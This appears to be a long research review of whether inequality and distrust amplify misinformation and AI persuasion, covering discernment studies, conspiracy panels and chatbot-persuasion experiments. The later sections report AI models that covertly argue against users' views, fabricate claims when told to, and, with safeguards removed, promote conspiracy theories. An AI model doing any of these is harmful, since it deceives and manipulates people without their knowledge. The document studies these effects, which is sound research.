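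Roozenbeek, van den Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in institutions and misinformation susceptibility both independently explain vaccine skepticism*, avoided most of these problems by studying one country. They tested 1,356 people from a Dutch panel, randomly selected to represent the population, with 12 headlines. People with more institutional trust were better at telling true headlines from false ones, after adjustment for age, sex, education, income and origin. The correlation was .14 for trust in political institutions such as parliament, .28 for health institutions such as family doctors, and .32 for trust in the government on vaccination.

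These correlations are modest. A correlation of .14 accounts for about 2% of the variation between people, and one of .32 for about 10%. In the Netherlands, general dislike of politicians barely predicts how well people judge news, while distrust of a specific source of expertise predicts it somewhat better. The survey also cannot show whether the distrust or the poor judgement came first.

The Dutch researchers also tested whether trust in health authorities makes people who fall for false claims more likely to accept vaccines anyway. If so, false beliefs would do more damage among the distrustful, which would support the thesis about AI manipulation. They found no sign of such an effect. People who were worse at discernment tended to worry more about vaccines, and this relationship was about as strong among those with high trust as among those with low trust. Poor discernment was not significantly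 related to parents refusing vaccines for their children, but only 85 of the 624 parents had refused any, which makes such a link hard to detect.

Generalized trust made almost no difference to discernment in the 16-country experiment. A one-standard-deviation rise in trust went with a 0.4 percentage point increase in discernment (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 0.8), compared with 4.9 points for the importance people attach to accuracy when sharing. The interval rules out a large effect in either direction. But the survey question covered trust in the people one meets in daily life, which is narrower than trust in strangers. The result also compares people within countries rather than the countries themselves.

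The Dutch result and the country ranking can both be right. Trusting the health authorities improves a person's judgement when the authorities are usually accurate, but may worsen it where officials or state media spread false claims. If so, the effect of trust depends on how reliable the institutions are, and a population's average level of trust is a poor guide to how well it judges news.

### Too gullible or too doubtful?

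Pfänder and Altay combined 303 results from 67 publications, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, and found that people were, on average, good at telling true news from false. Their ratings of true and false news differed by 1.12 standard deviations (d = 1.12), which is a large gap. They were also slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news (d = 0.32), so they erred toward skepticism rather than gullibility. Among participants whose individual ratings were available, 80% rated true news higher than false news, and 59% showed this skepticism bias.

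Other surveys have had similar results. The OECD's Truth Quest Survey found that people had more trouble identifying true claims than false or misleading ones, and that their confidence in their own ability did not correlate with their scores. *Risk Perceptions of Misinformation Exposure Across Platforms, Issues, Modalities, and Countries* reports that news users in all seven countries it covers, including Brazil, Mexico and the Netherlands, believe a high proportion of the information around them is false or misleading.

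If a public already errs on the side of doubt, more distrust could make its beliefs less accurate even while protecting it from some lies, because most people see far more true news than false. Suppose someone sees 950 true stories and 50 false ones. A person who judged them as participants did in study A would reject 475 true stories and believe 10 false ones, making 485 mistakes. A person who judged them as participants did in study B would reject 190 true stories and believe 25 false ones, making 215 mistakes. Discernment is the same in both cases. Study A's pattern would do less harm overall only if believing a false story were more than 19 times as damaging as rejecting a true one.

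Believing one fabricated story about a poisoned vaccine could sometimes be worse than doubting 19 reports about a budget. But an operation that aims to make people doubt everything would push them toward the habits of study A, and a measure of how many false stories they believe would show this as an improvement. Remedies for misinformation can also reduce false beliefs while making people more sceptical. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports both effects in experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

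The meta-analysis is a poor guide to distrustful countries because about 34% of its participants were American and 54% European, with only 6% from Asia and 2% from Africa. It also pools the other countries when comparing them with the United States, where discernment was 0.23 standard deviations higher and skepticism bias was about the same. With so little data from Asia and Africa, the pooled average could hide the credulity that the 16-country experiment suggests for India and other countries near the bottom.

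The results also depend on which headlines researchers use. Most of the experiments used false stories that fact-checkers had already debunked, which may be easier to spot. Three American projects, with 10,170 participants, instead collected headlines automatically and had people rate them soon after publication. Participants in these projects showed lower discernment and leaned toward believing false news. Newly made AI propaganda would resemble these fresh headlines more than the debunked ones, so I expect people to doubt it less than the average of d = 0.32 implies.

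Participants were also clearly too skeptical of news that favored the other political side (d = 0.58), but showed no significant bias when news suited their own politics (d = −0.20). They distinguished true news from false about equally well in both cases. In a society that distrusts along party lines, people may reject an honest report from an outlet they associate with the other side for much the same reason they reject a fabricated one.

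### What reaches people

How well people judge a headline matters only if they see it. Bertani, Cortese and colleagues (2026), in *Socioeconomic Determinants of the COVID-19 Infodemics*, studied which news circulated on Twitter in 2020–2022, using reliability ratings of news sites. Their main measure estimates what share of people's exposure to news links came from unreliable sites, based on how many followers each tweet could reach. In the formula for added harm, this measure is closer to the number of people exposed than to how well they judge news.

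They compared this measure with 20 indicators for 37 OECD countries, including the Gini coefficient and trust in government. They combined the indicators into a single score that captures as much of their variation as possible, instead of testing each one separately. The score's correlation with exposure to unreliable news rose in 2021 and then stayed at about .5 until May 2022. In 2020, the score correlated more strongly, at about .7, with how many of the shared links were unreliable and with how much people engaged with them.

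Social conditions as a group were therefore related to what circulated. But inequality and trust are only two of the 20 variables in the score, which also include median age, internet use, school results and terrorism, so the correlation can't show what either contributes. The choice of which end of such a score is positive is also arbitrary, so the size of the correlation doesn't show which kind of country had the worse news.

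A second analysis measured how much exposure to unreliable news varied over time. Exposure was steadier in countries that scored higher on a dimension the researchers associate with strong institutions (correlation −.30 in 2020 and −.44 in 2021, only the second statistically significant). But when the researchers grouped 88 countries by their pattern of exposure, the nine with a sharp spike in early 2021, as vaccination campaigns began, included Belgium, France and Singapore as well as Haiti, Nigeria and Venezuela. These nine countries are not obviously alike in wealth or inequality.

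### Why conspiracy surveys give a different picture

People in countries with democratic or open politics tend to believe less in conspiracy theories and to be better at telling true headlines from false ones. Inequality is a weak predictor of both. The findings on conspiracy belief and headline judgement differ most on distrust, which is closely tied to conspiracy belief but has no clear relationship with headline judgement across countries.

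In two American studies, people more inclined to believe in conspiracies were worse at sorting true statements from false, but not reliably more doubtful of statements in general. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) used political statements in one study and statements about COVID-19 vaccines in the other. It measured people's ability to sort true from false, which is close to discernment, separately from their general readiness to call statements true. In the vaccine study, a stronger inclination to believe in conspiracies went with much worse sorting (a correlation of −.48) but had almost no relationship with readiness to accept statements overall (.06).

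People who believe more conspiracy theories also tend to be worse at judging headlines. The two measures disagree when countries are compared, partly because they test different things. Some conspiracy questions partly measure distrust of the authorities, whereas a false headline about a COVID-19 cure involves no plot. People can believe that headline because they trust a relative, newspaper or minister who repeated it, so a trusting population could do badly on such headlines and still score low on conspiracy belief.

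Headline experiments better separate poor judgement from justified suspicion, but the 16-country experiment covers only one subject in one season of the pandemic. Testing the same people with both measures, on local political news as well as health claims, would show how much of the disagreement comes from differences between countries and how much from differences between the questions.

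## Does inequality or distrust cause false beliefs?

Inequality and distrust may cause some false beliefs, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that they are correlated with such beliefs. The usual explanation is that wide income gaps create anomie (the sense that society is breaking down) and lower people's trust in institutions and one another, and that people with less trust find false explanations more attractive.

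A chain like this has a smaller effect than any of its links. Marques, Williams and colleagues, in *Testing the socio-functional model*, cite a pooled analysis of surveys about precarity, the feeling of lasting financial insecurity. A rise of one standard deviation in precarity was associated with a fall of 0.20 standard deviations in institutional trust, and a fall of one standard deviation in trust with a rise of 0.46 in conspiracy belief. Multiplying the two shows that, even if both links were entirely causal, a rise of one standard deviation in precarity would raise conspiracy belief by only about 0.09 standard deviations through trust.

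### Inequality and trust

In *Trust in a Changing World*, a paper for the United Nations, Justino and Samarin (2024) compared countries' Gini coefficients, a measure of inequality, with answers to the World Values Survey. More unequal countries tended to have less trust in people in general (56 countries) and less trust in government (55 countries), though the link with trust in government was weaker. Justino and Samarin suggest that inequality widens the social distance between groups and makes society seem unjust. But the comparison does not adjust for national income, so poverty may explain some of the pattern.

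Trust in government is especially hard to explain by economic conditions. In the 2017–2022 surveys, 50% of people in low-income countries trusted their government, compared with 40% in high-income countries. Fewer than 3% of people in China, Vietnam and Singapore said they had no trust at all in their government, while more than half did in Brazil, Mexico and Peru. Some of this gap probably reflects what people feel safe saying, as Justino and Samarin warn. Trust in government can also fall while generalized trust rises, as happened in 11 countries between 2005–2009 and 2017–2022, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Chile.

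Corruption may explain part of the link between inequality and trust, since unequal countries are often corrupt. In World Values Survey data from 62 countries, people who think corruption is more widespread are less likely to trust others, especially in democracies. As perceived corruption rises from 4 to 10 on a ten-point scale, the estimated chance that someone trusts most people falls from 34% to 14% in a highly democratic country, compared with 17% to 11% in a highly autocratic one. The difference remains after controlling for inequality. One possible reason is that voters choose their officials in a democracy, so a corrupt official also reflects badly on fellow citizens.

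The surveys don't show whether seeing corruption lowers trust or the reverse. Experiments at least partly support the first explanation. Swedish participants expressed less trust in strangers after reading about corrupt officials. This is better evidence of causation than any available for the Gini coefficient, because researchers can't randomly assign levels of inequality to countries.

Trust in scientists is slightly higher in more unequal countries, so inequality does not go with lower trust in every institution. A follow-up analysis in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* suggests that corrupt countries, mainly in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, largely account for this pattern. People in these countries may see scientists as an honest alternative to the elite, though this explanation is tentative because the test had little statistical power. The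 same survey found no reliable correlation (.14) between countries' trust in scientists and their trust in government. A population that distrusts its government may therefore still listen to other sources that could correct a false claim.

### The anomie explanation

Salvador Casara tested whether anomie connects inequality with conspiracy belief, starting with a survey of 515 Australians. Participants estimated how many of every 100 Australians were very poor, poor, average, wealthy or very wealthy, which gave each a score for perceived inequality. They also rated how true it was that the official version of events very often hides the truth. People who perceived more inequality agreed more with this statement, but the correlation was only .15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in agreement. Adjusting for politics, age, gender, education and income barely changed the correlation.

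Anomie statistically accounted for about 70% of this association. However, the anomie questionnaire includes questions about whether the government is legitimate and its laws effective, so someone who distrusts the government would score high on both measures, whatever they thought about inequality. Relative deprivation, the feeling of being unfairly worse off than others, has the same problem. It correlates consistently with conspiracy belief, but *Emotional pathways linking relative deprivation experiences to conspiracy beliefs* notes that both involve blaming powerful others, so overlapping definitions may explain some of the correlation.

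Salvador Casara then ran experiments in which people imagined living in a fictional society called Bimboola. All participants belonged to its middle class, earned the same income and chose from the same houses, cars and holidays. Some were randomly assigned to a Bimboola where the rich had far more than the middle class and the poor far less, and others to one with small gaps between the classes. All participants then rated statements such as "A lot of things get covered up here in Bimboola" on a scale from 1 to 7.

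Among 96 students, the average rating was 4.11 in the unequal Bimboola and 3.30 in the more equal one, a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations. Among 296 US residents, the averages were 4.01 and 2.60, an even larger difference of 1.16 standard deviations. The US result is more reliable, because the thesis also gives an overall student average of 4.34, which is impossible if neither group averaged more than 4.11.

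These ratings were about Bimboola, though. Someone who learns that a country's rich live in luxury while its poor have almost nothing may reasonably guess that its leaders hide things, but that doesn't make them more likely to believe a conspiracy theory about their own country.

Salvador Casara's third experiment described a fictional society called Kalo to 56 Italian students. The unequal version of Kalo also had a flat tax and an economy that depended on a few multinational companies. One of the four conspiracy statements was that multinationals secretly exploit Kalo's workers. Students given the unequal version believed more in conspiracies, but they may have been reacting to the multinationals rather than to the income gap.

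In two more realistic experiments in China, with 191 and 210 participants, researchers changed how unequal people thought actual Chinese society was. Participants led to see more inequality believed more in conspiracy theories about the rich, apparently because they thought worse of rich people's morals. In the second experiment, they also believed more in conspiracy theories about the poor, and anomie, the sense that society is falling apart, seemed to explain only that increase. So inequality may make some conspiracy theories more attractive even without anomie. A single experimental session can't show whether such effects last.

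Marques and colleagues also tested beliefs about a real country, but they varied financial insecurity instead of inequality. They asked 285 Australians to imagine a society in which pay either kept up with the cost of living or fell behind. Participants then rated their trust in the actual Australian government and their belief in conspiracy theories about the country's cost-of-living crisis. Those who imagined pay falling behind felt much less secure than the other group (a difference of 2.84 standard deviations). However, on five-point scales, the two groups did not differ significantly in trust (2.77 versus 2.86) or conspiracy belief (2.61 versus 2.52).

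With 285 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as those in Bimboola. Both results could be right if people draw conclusions about the society in the story without changing their view of their own society. Another possibility is that inequality matters and personal insecurity does not, which these experiments can't rule out because none varied both.

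The step from anomie to belief is also in doubt. Anomie is supposed to increase belief partly by making people feel less in control. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020) tested the effect of control in six online studies, reported in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* Manipulating people's sense of control had no effect on their conspiracy beliefs, although people who felt less in control did hold these beliefs more strongly.

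People who think society is breaking down may also turn to religion, put more faith in science, or persuade themselves that the economic system is fair. *Perceptions of anomie in society shape support for wealth redistribution* (Kirkland, Klebl and colleagues, 2026) found that this perception can raise support for redistribution by making people want drastic change, but can also lower it by making them expect the government to mismanage the money.

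### Which comes first?

Panel studies survey the same people several times, so researchers can check whether distrust rises before false belief or after it. The standard method, the cross-lagged panel model, predicts each person's belief in one survey from their distrust in the previous survey, holding their previous belief constant. It also predicts their distrust from their previous belief, holding their previous distrust constant.

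This method can mistake a stable difference between people for a change. Suppose Anna always distrusts the government and usually scores 4 out of 5 on conspiracy belief, while Ben trusts it and usually scores 2. In one survey both score 3, perhaps because each misread a question. In the next survey they return to 4 and 2. Because their earlier scores were the same, the standard model treats Anna's rise and Ben's fall as an effect of distrust, although neither person's usual level of belief has changed.

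A random-intercept cross-lagged panel model avoids this by splitting each score into three parts:

score = average for that survey + the person's stable difference from the average + a temporary deviation

The random intercept captures the stable difference between people, so the model uses only temporary deviations to study which change comes first. It tests whether Anna tends to believe more than usual after a survey in which she was more distrustful than usual. It does not compare Anna with Ben, and it excludes anything that stays constant about them, such as their upbringing. The results can still be wrong if something that changes over time, such as a scandal, affects both distrust and belief.

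Adamus, Šrol and colleagues (2025) used both models on the same data in *Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations between conspiracy beliefs*. They surveyed 925 Slovaks in October 2021, summer 2022 and spring 2023 about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, trust in institutions and worry about their own finances. In the standard model, which they preregistered, financial worry did not predict later distrust, so the data did not support the first link of the chain. Conspiracy belief predicted later financial worry rather than the reverse, while conspiracy belief and distrust each predicted the other. People who believe in malevolent plots may become more pessimistic about their own prospects.

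The random-intercept model they added later did not confirm this pattern. Most of the association came from differences between people. Slovaks who generally trusted institutions less also generally believed more of the conspiracy theories. The correlation was −.79, so strong that the two questionnaires may largely measure one attitude, since one covers trust in bodies such as the Ministry of Health and the other covers plots behind COVID-19 and its vaccines.

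The results for changes within individuals were mixed. Between the first and second surveys, people who trusted institutions less than usual went on to believe more and worry more, and people who believed more than usual went on to worry more. None of these effects appeared between the second and third surveys. Instead, people who worried more than usual went on to believe more, and people who believed more than usual went on to trust less.

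Three variables over two intervals gave 12 possible effects of this kind, and five were significant. Chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, so some real change probably occurred. But no effect appeared in both intervals, and none of the three chains that Adamus and colleagues tested was significant. They conclude that stable differences between people mainly drove the results of the standard model. Half of the original 1,838 participants had dropped out by the third survey, and younger and less educated people were more likely to do so.

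Marques and colleagues ran two preregistered panel studies of financial insecurity and belief in conspiracy theories. The first surveyed 637 Australians four times over three months in 2023. The second followed 832 people in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand for up to 12 monthly surveys. In both, people who generally felt less financially secure tended to believe more in conspiracy theories. But when people became less secure than usual, their belief did not later increase, and increases in belief did not lead to more insecurity.

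When Marques and colleagues applied the standard model to the first study's data, insecurity predicted later increases in conspiracy belief, but the effect disappeared in the random-intercept model. In the second study, a one-point rise in insecurity on a five-point scale preceded a rise of 0.025 points in agreement that the cost-of-living crisis was a government plot (95% confidence interval −0.003 to 0.054). Even the top of that range is a small effect. Neither study included trust in its main model, so they test whether insecurity causes conspiracy belief but not whether distrust does.

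Conspiracy beliefs barely change over a few months, so such effects are hard to detect. *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories* followed 498 Australians and New Zealanders for six months and found that about 91% of the variation in belief was between people and 9% within them. Much larger samples can detect small effects. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* (Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues, 2024) used four annual surveys of 55,269 New Zealanders. People whose sense of control or belonging fell later believed slightly more in conspiracies. This gives the anomie explanation some support outside the laboratory, but it contrasts with the null results of Stojanov and colleagues.

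The panel studies make it unlikely that a hard year turns many people into conspiracy believers, but they are weaker evidence against lasting effects of early life. Growing up in a corrupt or unequal place might make someone distrustful and suspicious by the age of 25, and both traits might then last. This effect would appear entirely in the stable differences between people, which the random-intercept model sets aside. Education or personality could equally explain those differences, and panels that run for a year or two can't tell these explanations apart.

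National inequality and trust usually change slowly, so a lifelong effect of high inequality or low trust is the kind that would make some countries more vulnerable to AI manipulation than others. Researchers have tested this kind of effect least. If it exists, a government that reduced inequality might have to wait many years for false belief to fall.

### The feedback loop

False beliefs can lower trust as well as result from low trust. Adamus and colleagues suggest that distrust and conspiracy belief may reinforce each other, and they found each direction once in their within-person results. Lower trust in 2021 preceded more conspiracy belief in 2022, and more conspiracy belief in 2022 preceded lower trust in 2023.

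The loss of trust may be selective. *Looking for Ties with Secret Agendas During the Pandemic* reports that Belgians who were more inclined to see conspiracies trusted political institutions much less (a standardized coefficient of −0.57). The belief that politicians were exploiting the pandemic statistically accounted for about a fifth of this association. Trust in medical personnel was no lower among those more inclined to see conspiracies. These are associations at one point in time, but they suggest that people who distrust politicians may still listen to their own doctor.

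A rough calculation shows how much a loop could add to the effect of a campaign. Suppose that false belief and distrust raise each other equally, that a rise of one standard deviation in either directly adds *a* standard deviations to the other, and that nothing else links them. Then:

correlation = 2*a* ÷ (1 + *a*²)

total rise in belief = initial rise ÷ (1 − *a*²)

The correlation of .46 in the pooled surveys gives an *a* of 0.24, so the loop adds about 6% to the initial rise. The Slovak correlation of .79 gives an *a* of 0.49, so the loop adds about 32%. If education or personality produces part of the correlation, the loop adds less.

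By this estimate, the loop would make a campaign moderately more harmful but would not cause a runaway collapse of trust. The estimate covers only effects within each person. The loop would be stronger if distrust also spread between people or drove readers away from reliable newspapers. Its importance also depends on the campaign's aim. Operations designed to make people distrust institutions, like the ones Goldstein and colleagues describe, would act on distrust directly.

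### When distrust is warranted

Distrust is sometimes justified. Adamus and colleagues point out that people in precarious conditions may have had bad experiences with institutions, which gives them "real and rational reasons" for suspicion. The 68-country survey makes a similar point about science, whose history includes unethical experiments on non-white people. *Economic inequality and conspiracy theories* (Salvador Casara, 2022) argues that conspiracy beliefs reflect the times people live in, not merely individual irrationality.

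An invented example shows why this matters for manipulation. A rumor accuses a minister of stealing vaccine money. Ministers do this 30% of the time in a corrupt country and 3% of the time in a clean one. In both countries, such a rumor is three times as likely to circulate if the theft happened as if it didn't. A careful citizen of the corrupt country triples the starting odds of 30:70 to 90:70, which makes the accusation 56% likely to be true. A careful citizen of the clean country goes from 3:97 to 9:97, or about 8%.

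Both citizens reason equally well, but if a foreign operator uses AI to invent the rumor, it will probably convince only the one in the corrupt country. Corruption would be responsible for this amplification, and distrust is a reasonable response to corruption. If someone persuaded that country's citizens to trust their ministers more while the ministers went on stealing, the citizens would reject this false rumor and many true ones as well.

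Warranted distrust does not justify every false belief. Evidence that ministers steal is a good reason to doubt their accounts of public spending, but hardly any reason to think that vaccines cause infertility, one of the claims in the Slovak survey. But the officials who could refute the vaccine claim may work for the same government. People with good reason to ignore the health ministry can learn the truth only if they trust someone else who knows it, such as a doctor or a scientist with no ties to the ministry.

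## Does AI persuasion work better on people who distrust institutions?

No experiment seems to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence suggests that chatbots are less persuasive to people who distrust AI, but someone can distrust the government and still believe a chatbot. Researchers have usually asked participants how much they trust AI, and less often how much they trust parliament, the courts or the press. Most of the experiments took place in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Poland.

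### How far a conversation moves people

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat in writing with a language model instructed to change their mind, and then rate the statement again. A control group chats about something unrelated. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from UK adults, covering 707 issues and 19 models. On average, a conversation moved people by 9.4 points, or 15.2 points if they had initially disagreed. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about 50% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

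Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The 6,923 UK participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a model. AI moved their opinions by about 14 points. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved them by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and members of the public by 4.7. Debaters who practiced against the AI that had beaten them improved only to 9.7. In a separate test, participants could give a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7.

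In a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders.

Opinions about well-known politicians seem harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had a model argue to participants for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 US presidential election. Afterwards, the two groups' preferences differed by only 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the difference was about 10 points.

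All these participants had agreed to talk about politics for pay. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion instead. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one version argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation openly devoted to the subject. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot would have shifted about 1% of votes, too small an effect to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted 21%.

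Lack of exposure explains part of this tenfold gap. Four in ten users of the covert chatbot never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. But the estimated effect on people who did receive its arguments was only 0.068. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a whole conversation. The covert chatbot's sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open one.

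### Persuasion by volume of facts

Models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of apparent facts. In the 2025 UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions, including ones to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more effective than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion.

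The 2026 experiments support this. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. When they made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the coached debaters, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it was no longer more persuasive than the debaters.

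Models tend to be less accurate when they make more claims. In the 2025 experiments, the claims of a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate 78% of the time under other instructions, but only 62% of the time when it was told to focus on information. False claims don't seem to be more persuasive because they are false, though. A model told to fabricate information made more false claims than one given ordinary instructions to use facts, but it was no more persuasive.

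Participants in the 2026 experiments also did not notice the errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Trust might matter here because a long list of claims probably works best on someone who accepts most of them without checking.

### Distrust as a weakness or a shield

Distrust could make AI persuasion more harmful because someone who doesn't believe newspapers, doctors, or officials has nowhere to check what a chatbot said and may dismiss corrections. But the same person may also discount whatever anyone tells them, including a chatbot, which would make persuasion less harmful.

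Distrust can make a person harder to persuade at first but also harder to correct later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot raises belief in a false rumor by 12 points among trusting people and 8 points among distrustful people. The health ministry then publishes a correction, which removes three-quarters of the rise in the trusting group but only a quarter in the distrustful group. Belief is now 3 points above its starting level among trusting people and 6 points above it among distrustful people. A researcher who measured belief straight after the conversation would conclude that distrust protects people, while one who measured it after the correction would conclude that distrust doubles the harm. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure belief straight after the conversation.

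It also matters what people distrust. Someone who has stopped trusting the news may turn to a chatbot as a source with no obvious loyalties, much as some people in corrupt countries seem to see scientists as an alternative to the elite. Someone else may see the chatbot as a product of the elite, in which case distrust of institutions would put them off it.

### Which people move more

Lin and colleagues looked for the kinds of voters who moved most, using a causal forest, a method that repeatedly splits participants into groups to find where an effect differs. They did not include institutional trust in this analysis. In Canada, trust in AI ranked first of 19 traits, and people who trusted AI more moved further. In Poland, age ranked first, and older voters moved less. Education and income were included in both countries but ranked first in neither. The researchers ran this analysis after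 seeing the results, and they ranked traits by how often the method used them to split people, which is not the same as how much difference each trait made.

Other evidence on trust in AI is weaker. Velez and colleagues found that covert persuasion moved people who trusted the chatbot service by 0.060 standard deviations and people who didn't by 0.021, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .38). The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.044 for the difference, so the experiment had a good chance of detecting a gap only if it was about 0.12 or larger, over three times the overall effect of covert persuasion. The result therefore can't rule out a meaningful role for trust.

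*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports that a model's supposed national origin made no difference to how well it persuaded people, although participants started out with less "human-like" trust (the kind they would place in a person) in a model labeled as Chinese. Trust in AI predicted people's opinions after the conversation in only one of the four experimental conditions. In that condition, people who trusted the model to work well moved toward its position, while those with more human-like trust in it moved away. One hypothesis is that the second group saw the model as an agent of a rival country.

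Experiments that make people suspicious give better evidence of cause and effect. Before the conversation, some of the 3,208 American participants in Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, saw a short warning that someone can instruct a model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the model would argue for added no detectable protection.

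The warning made participants wary of one conversation but did not significantly lower their trust in AI in general, so their protection came from something closer to attention than to a distrustful outlook. The result gives only indirect support to the idea that people who distrust AI or institutions are better protected. Suspicion also does not protect people completely. Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but their views still shifted.

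Suspicion can also make true messages less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had a chatbot talk with people and try to correct an economic misconception they held. A hint that the chatbot was biased against their political party reduced the effect of the correction by 28%. A distrustful public might therefore be harder to either mislead or inform with AI.

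Few other traits make a clear difference. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of the UK participants changed AI's lead over human persuaders, and only two did. AI's lead was larger among people who started out further from the position it argued for (8.7 points against 3.7) and among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 against 5.4). These figures measure only AI's lead, so they would not reveal a group that AI and human persuaders both found easy to persuade. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that discussing a policy with a model moved voters 3.5 points toward the model's political leaning. Familiarity with such models, news consumption and interest in politics did not change the size of this shift.

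Tailoring messages to the individual adds little. This matters because Goldstein and colleagues argued that a divided society makes it easier for propagandists to tailor messages to narrow groups. In the 2025 UK experiments, giving a model information about the person it was talking to added 0.43 points on average, and always less than 1 point. In Poland, removing such information made no significant difference. Tailoring could still matter in other ways, such as by helping an operator choose whom to contact.

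The people who distrust most may also be missing from these studies. Velez and colleagues e-mailed 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 enrolled, or about 1 in 1,100. Someone suspicious of AI, universities or unexpected e-mails is unlikely to sign up for an unfamiliar chatbot service. If the chatbot would have changed such people's views by a different amount, comparing more and less trusting volunteers would understate how much trust matters.

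### Comparing the United States, Canada and Poland

The experiments by Lin and colleagues give the best comparison between countries, because the same team asked voters in all three about their preference between two candidates. The figures below show the final gap in preference, on a 100-point scale, between people who talked to the two opposing chatbots.

| | United States, 2024 | Canada, 2025 | Poland, 2025 |
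|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in preference (95% confidence interval) | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Gap when the model avoided facts and evidence | Not tested | 4.2 | 2.2 |

These results do not fit the amplification claim well. The United States has the widest income gaps of the three countries, but the effect was smallest there. Surveys usually find that generalized trust is highest in Canada and lowest in Poland, with the United States in between, yet the effect was equally large in Canada and Poland. Three countries are too few to estimate the effect of trust or inequality, but Americans were probably harder to persuade for some other reason.

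A likelier explanation is that Canadian and Polish voters knew less about some of their candidates, so a chatbot that persuades by supplying information had more to tell them. Trump had dominated American politics for nearly a decade, and most voters had little left to learn about him. In Canada, Mark Carney had entered electoral politics only that year, and in Poland, Karol Nawrocki, a historian, was running for national office for the first time.

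Lin and colleagues' experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize some psychedelic drugs supports this explanation. Most people had probably thought about the measure much less than about the presidency. Among people without extreme views on it, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it. That gap is nearly eight times the one in the US presidential experiment. Leaving out people with extreme views accounts for some of the difference, but the subject of a conversation can clearly matter more than whether it takes place in the United States or Poland.

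The experiments also differed in design. About half of the American conversations were about the candidates' personalities, and these had less effect than the ones about policy. The estimates imply a gap of about 3.8 points for policy conversations and about 2 points for personality conversations, so topic explains only a little of the difference from Canada and Poland. The interviews also took place at different times before the vote. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, the Canadians took part in the week before their election and the Poles in the two weeks before theirs.

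International surveys have generally found more trust in AI in China and India than in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and people in China and India also tend to report high trust in their institutions. If trust in AI makes people easier for a chatbot to persuade, the most exposed populations may include some of those that trust their institutions most. This would fit the 16-country headline experiment, in which China and India both ranked near the bottom for telling true news from false. But this is an inference from national averages, and the Canadian result, which compares Canadians with one another, may not apply to differences between Canada and China.

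If low trust makes AI-enabled manipulation more harmful, the most worrying case is a country where people distrust institutions but trust AI. They would be open to a chatbot's claims and reluctant to accept an official correction. Surveys that measure both kinds of trust in the same people could show where this combination is common.

### Conspiracy theories and corrections

Conspiracy theories are a useful test because distrustful people tend to believe more of them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The sizes of the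 two effects were statistically indistinguishable. With its safeguards in place, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory.

Very large changes in belief, of 40 points or more, were more common among people who heard arguments against their theory (16%) than among those who heard arguments for it (7%). The model that promoted theories also had little effect on the social media posts that participants drafted. It seems to have convinced many people that a theory was plausible, but few that it was certainly true.

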